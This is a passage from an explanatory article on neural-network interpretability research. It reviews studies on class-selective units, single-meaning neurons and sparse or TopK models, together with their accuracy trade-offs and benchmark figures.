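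The effect of the penalty depended on which layers it was applied to. When Leavitt and Morcos applied it only to the first three layers, accuracy rose in ResNet18 and hardly changed in ResNet20. When they applied it only to the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a point at best and ResNet20 got worse. Class selectivity therefore seems to be more useful near the output, where the network has to choose a class.

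Changing a network's selectivity affected its robustness as well as its accuracy on clean photographs. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found that less selective networks coped better with natural distortions such as blur and noise, while more selective networks better resisted adversarial attacks.

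### Checking that selectivity had not moved

A network could reduce the penalty by rotating its activations, so that single units became less selective while weighted sums of them stayed just as selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways, first by comparing networks with canonical correlation analysis, which treats two layers as identical if a rotation or any other reversible linear transformation turns one layer's activations into the other's. Except at the weakest penalty on Tiny ImageNet, the penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the activations.

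This comparison doesn't show whether the difference had anything to do with selectivity. For the second check, the researchers searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average class selectivity. As expected, these directions were more selective than the single units, but their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had reduced selectivity across the layer's directions generally.

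The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the most selective directions were about equally selective whatever the penalty. This is expected because the output layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so those activations must separate the classes along some directions. Near the output, the penalty may well have moved selectivity from single units to other directions instead of removing it.

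A network can also lower the index without making a unit less selective. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on cats and 0 on everything else. If the network adds 10 to all of the unit's activations, they become 11 and 10, and the index falls from 1 to 0.05. The unit still separates cats perfectly, and the next layer can subtract the 10. But Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty also lowered precision, the share of a unit's top images that belong to one class. Adding a constant doesn't change which images activate a unit most, so the networks must have done more than that.

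### Recognising cats without cat neurons

In a post about this work, Meta AI (2020) compared class selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to speed but doesn't propel the car. Meta AI argued that researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons if networks without them recognise cats just as well.

The training experiments show that a network can classify accurately without relying on selective units, so a network's accuracy doesn't prove that it relies on them. A network that has cat neurons may still use them, even though another network manages without. Deletion experiments on scene networks found units that some classes depended on heavily.

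Class selectivity is also only one kind of selectivity. Edges appear in every class, so the penalty doesn't discourage edge detectors, and a network with very low class selectivity could still have many units that a person can describe. In CIFAR-10, a wheel unit would respond mainly to cars and trucks, so the penalty would discourage it almost as much as a car unit, and we can't tell from the experiment which of the two the network can do without.

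For edges, the evidence points the other way. *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (Ukita, 2018) studied how strongly units in convolutional networks prefer edges at a particular angle. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita found that this selectivity correlated with accuracy on new images, and that deleting the most orientation-selective units did more damage than deleting the least selective. The two results are compatible, because an edge detector can be very selective for orientation and not at all for class. But Ukita's evidence is from correlations and ablation, so it doesn't show whether a network could learn to do without orientation-selective units. Penalising orientation selectivity during training would be a fairer comparison.

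Leavitt and Morcos caution that they tested only convolutional image classifiers, and these were small even for 2020. An average over all units may also be less informative in larger models, because it could hide opposite trends in different groups of units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) distinguishes "Rosetta Neurons", which have counterparts in other models, from the rest. In two families of image models, the share of Rosetta Neurons with a single apparent meaning rose with model size, while the share among the other units fell.

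### Why networks learn selective units at all

Ordinary training produces class-selective units even though they may be largely unnecessary. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues including Leavitt and Morcos (2023) suggest that these units are mostly left over from the beginning of training. The team measured selectivity in ResNet-50 after each epoch, or pass through the ImageNet training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

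The team then applied a strong penalty, with α = −20, to the early and intermediate layers. Networks penalised from the start did much worse than ordinary ones and had not caught up after 60 epochs, while those penalised from the second epoch on did almost as well as ordinary ones. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs didn't help either.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training. They speculate that the network initially behaves almost like a single linear layer, so later layers can reuse crude class signals from earlier ones. But when they lifted the penalty on selectivity after four epochs, the network recovered by epoch 20, so missing the early peak did no permanent harm.

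The strength of the penalty may also matter. With α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the cross-entropy of random guessing among 1,000 classes (6.9). A term that large could disrupt the start of training regardless of what it penalised. Starting with α = −1 made little difference. An equally strong penalty on something unrelated to class would show how much of the damage comes from losing selectivity.

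Specialised units may also be useful for some kinds of data. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output. The networks received no cluster labels. With ReLU units, about 16% of the active units had weights closely aligned with one cluster, and about two thirds of these had most of their activity on inputs from that cluster. With SwiGLU, a gated type of unit common in modern language models, the figures were 58% and 72%.

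Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that, as the number of clusters grows, such networks can learn the task from far fewer examples than methods that look for one small set of directions relevant to all the data. This gives a reason for units to specialise, but the proof doesn't compare these networks with the same networks prevented from specialising. Leavitt and Morcos made that comparison on real photographs and found little benefit from class selectivity.

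### The price of single-meaning units

Other researchers want more interpretable units, whether or not networks need them. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says it is unsettled whether to encourage or inhibit single-meaning units. It cites one study in which reducing them improved performance and another in which they were associated with greater model capacity. Rewarding class selectivity clearly hurt the 2020 networks, but most recent attempts instead limit how many units can be active at once.

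In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) kept only the 64 largest activations in the residual stream after every layer except the last two. Individual units then responded to a much narrower range of tokens. The table compares their largest model, with 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, with an ordinary model of the same depth and width. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

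| Test | Ordinary model | TopK model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out web text | 9.33 | 11.63 | – |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 11.73 | 21.98 | – |
| School science questions, ARC-Easy (%) | 64.1 | 32.6 | About 25 |
| Choosing how a passage continues, HellaSwag (%) | 37.5 | 27.9 | 25 |
| Resolving pronouns, WinoGrande (%) | 53.2 | 52.3 | 50 |

The constrained model lost about four fifths of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing on the science questions, although Takahashi and colleagues write that the constraint "does not materially degrade" performance. It did about as well as the ordinary model on WinoGrande, but the ordinary model barely beat guessing there, so there was little advantage to lose.

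Adding units can make up for limiting how many are active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 units, but only eight can be active for any token. They scored 100 of the units by having GPT-4o-mini describe what activated each one, then use the description to decide which of 20 new text samples would activate it. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for units in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. For units in an ordinary model of the same width, it was right 66.7% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the limit on activity, not the extra width.

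The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the ordinary model with the same prediction error. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that reducing the number of active units from 64 to eight requires about 2.3 times as many units to keep the error constant. When they trained an ordinary, narrower layer to reproduce the sparse layer's output, each of its units mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. We would expect this if superposition comes from squeezing many features into fewer units. It is unknown whether the same trade-off holds for models that generate more than children's stories.

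Mixture-of-experts models use only some groups of units for each input, which could reduce the computation needed to run very wide layers. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, built one that limits activity within each group and favours the groups with the sparsest activity. They report much better interpretability than in dense models, with comparable performance on chess and language. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers restrict connections instead of activity and need far more computing power than ordinary models.

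A training penalty can also lower accuracy without making units more selective. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) arranged the units of a vision transformer on a grid and penalised differences between neighbours' weights. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6% with the penalty, while average selectivity barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they measured selectivity by class, so they could have missed units that became more selective for textures or parts of objects.

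*DUNE* (2026) splits the mixed units of a trained network without retraining it for sparsity, and the split preserves the network's predictions. In language models, the resulting units came closest to having a single meaning when the evaluation counted only their stronger activations.
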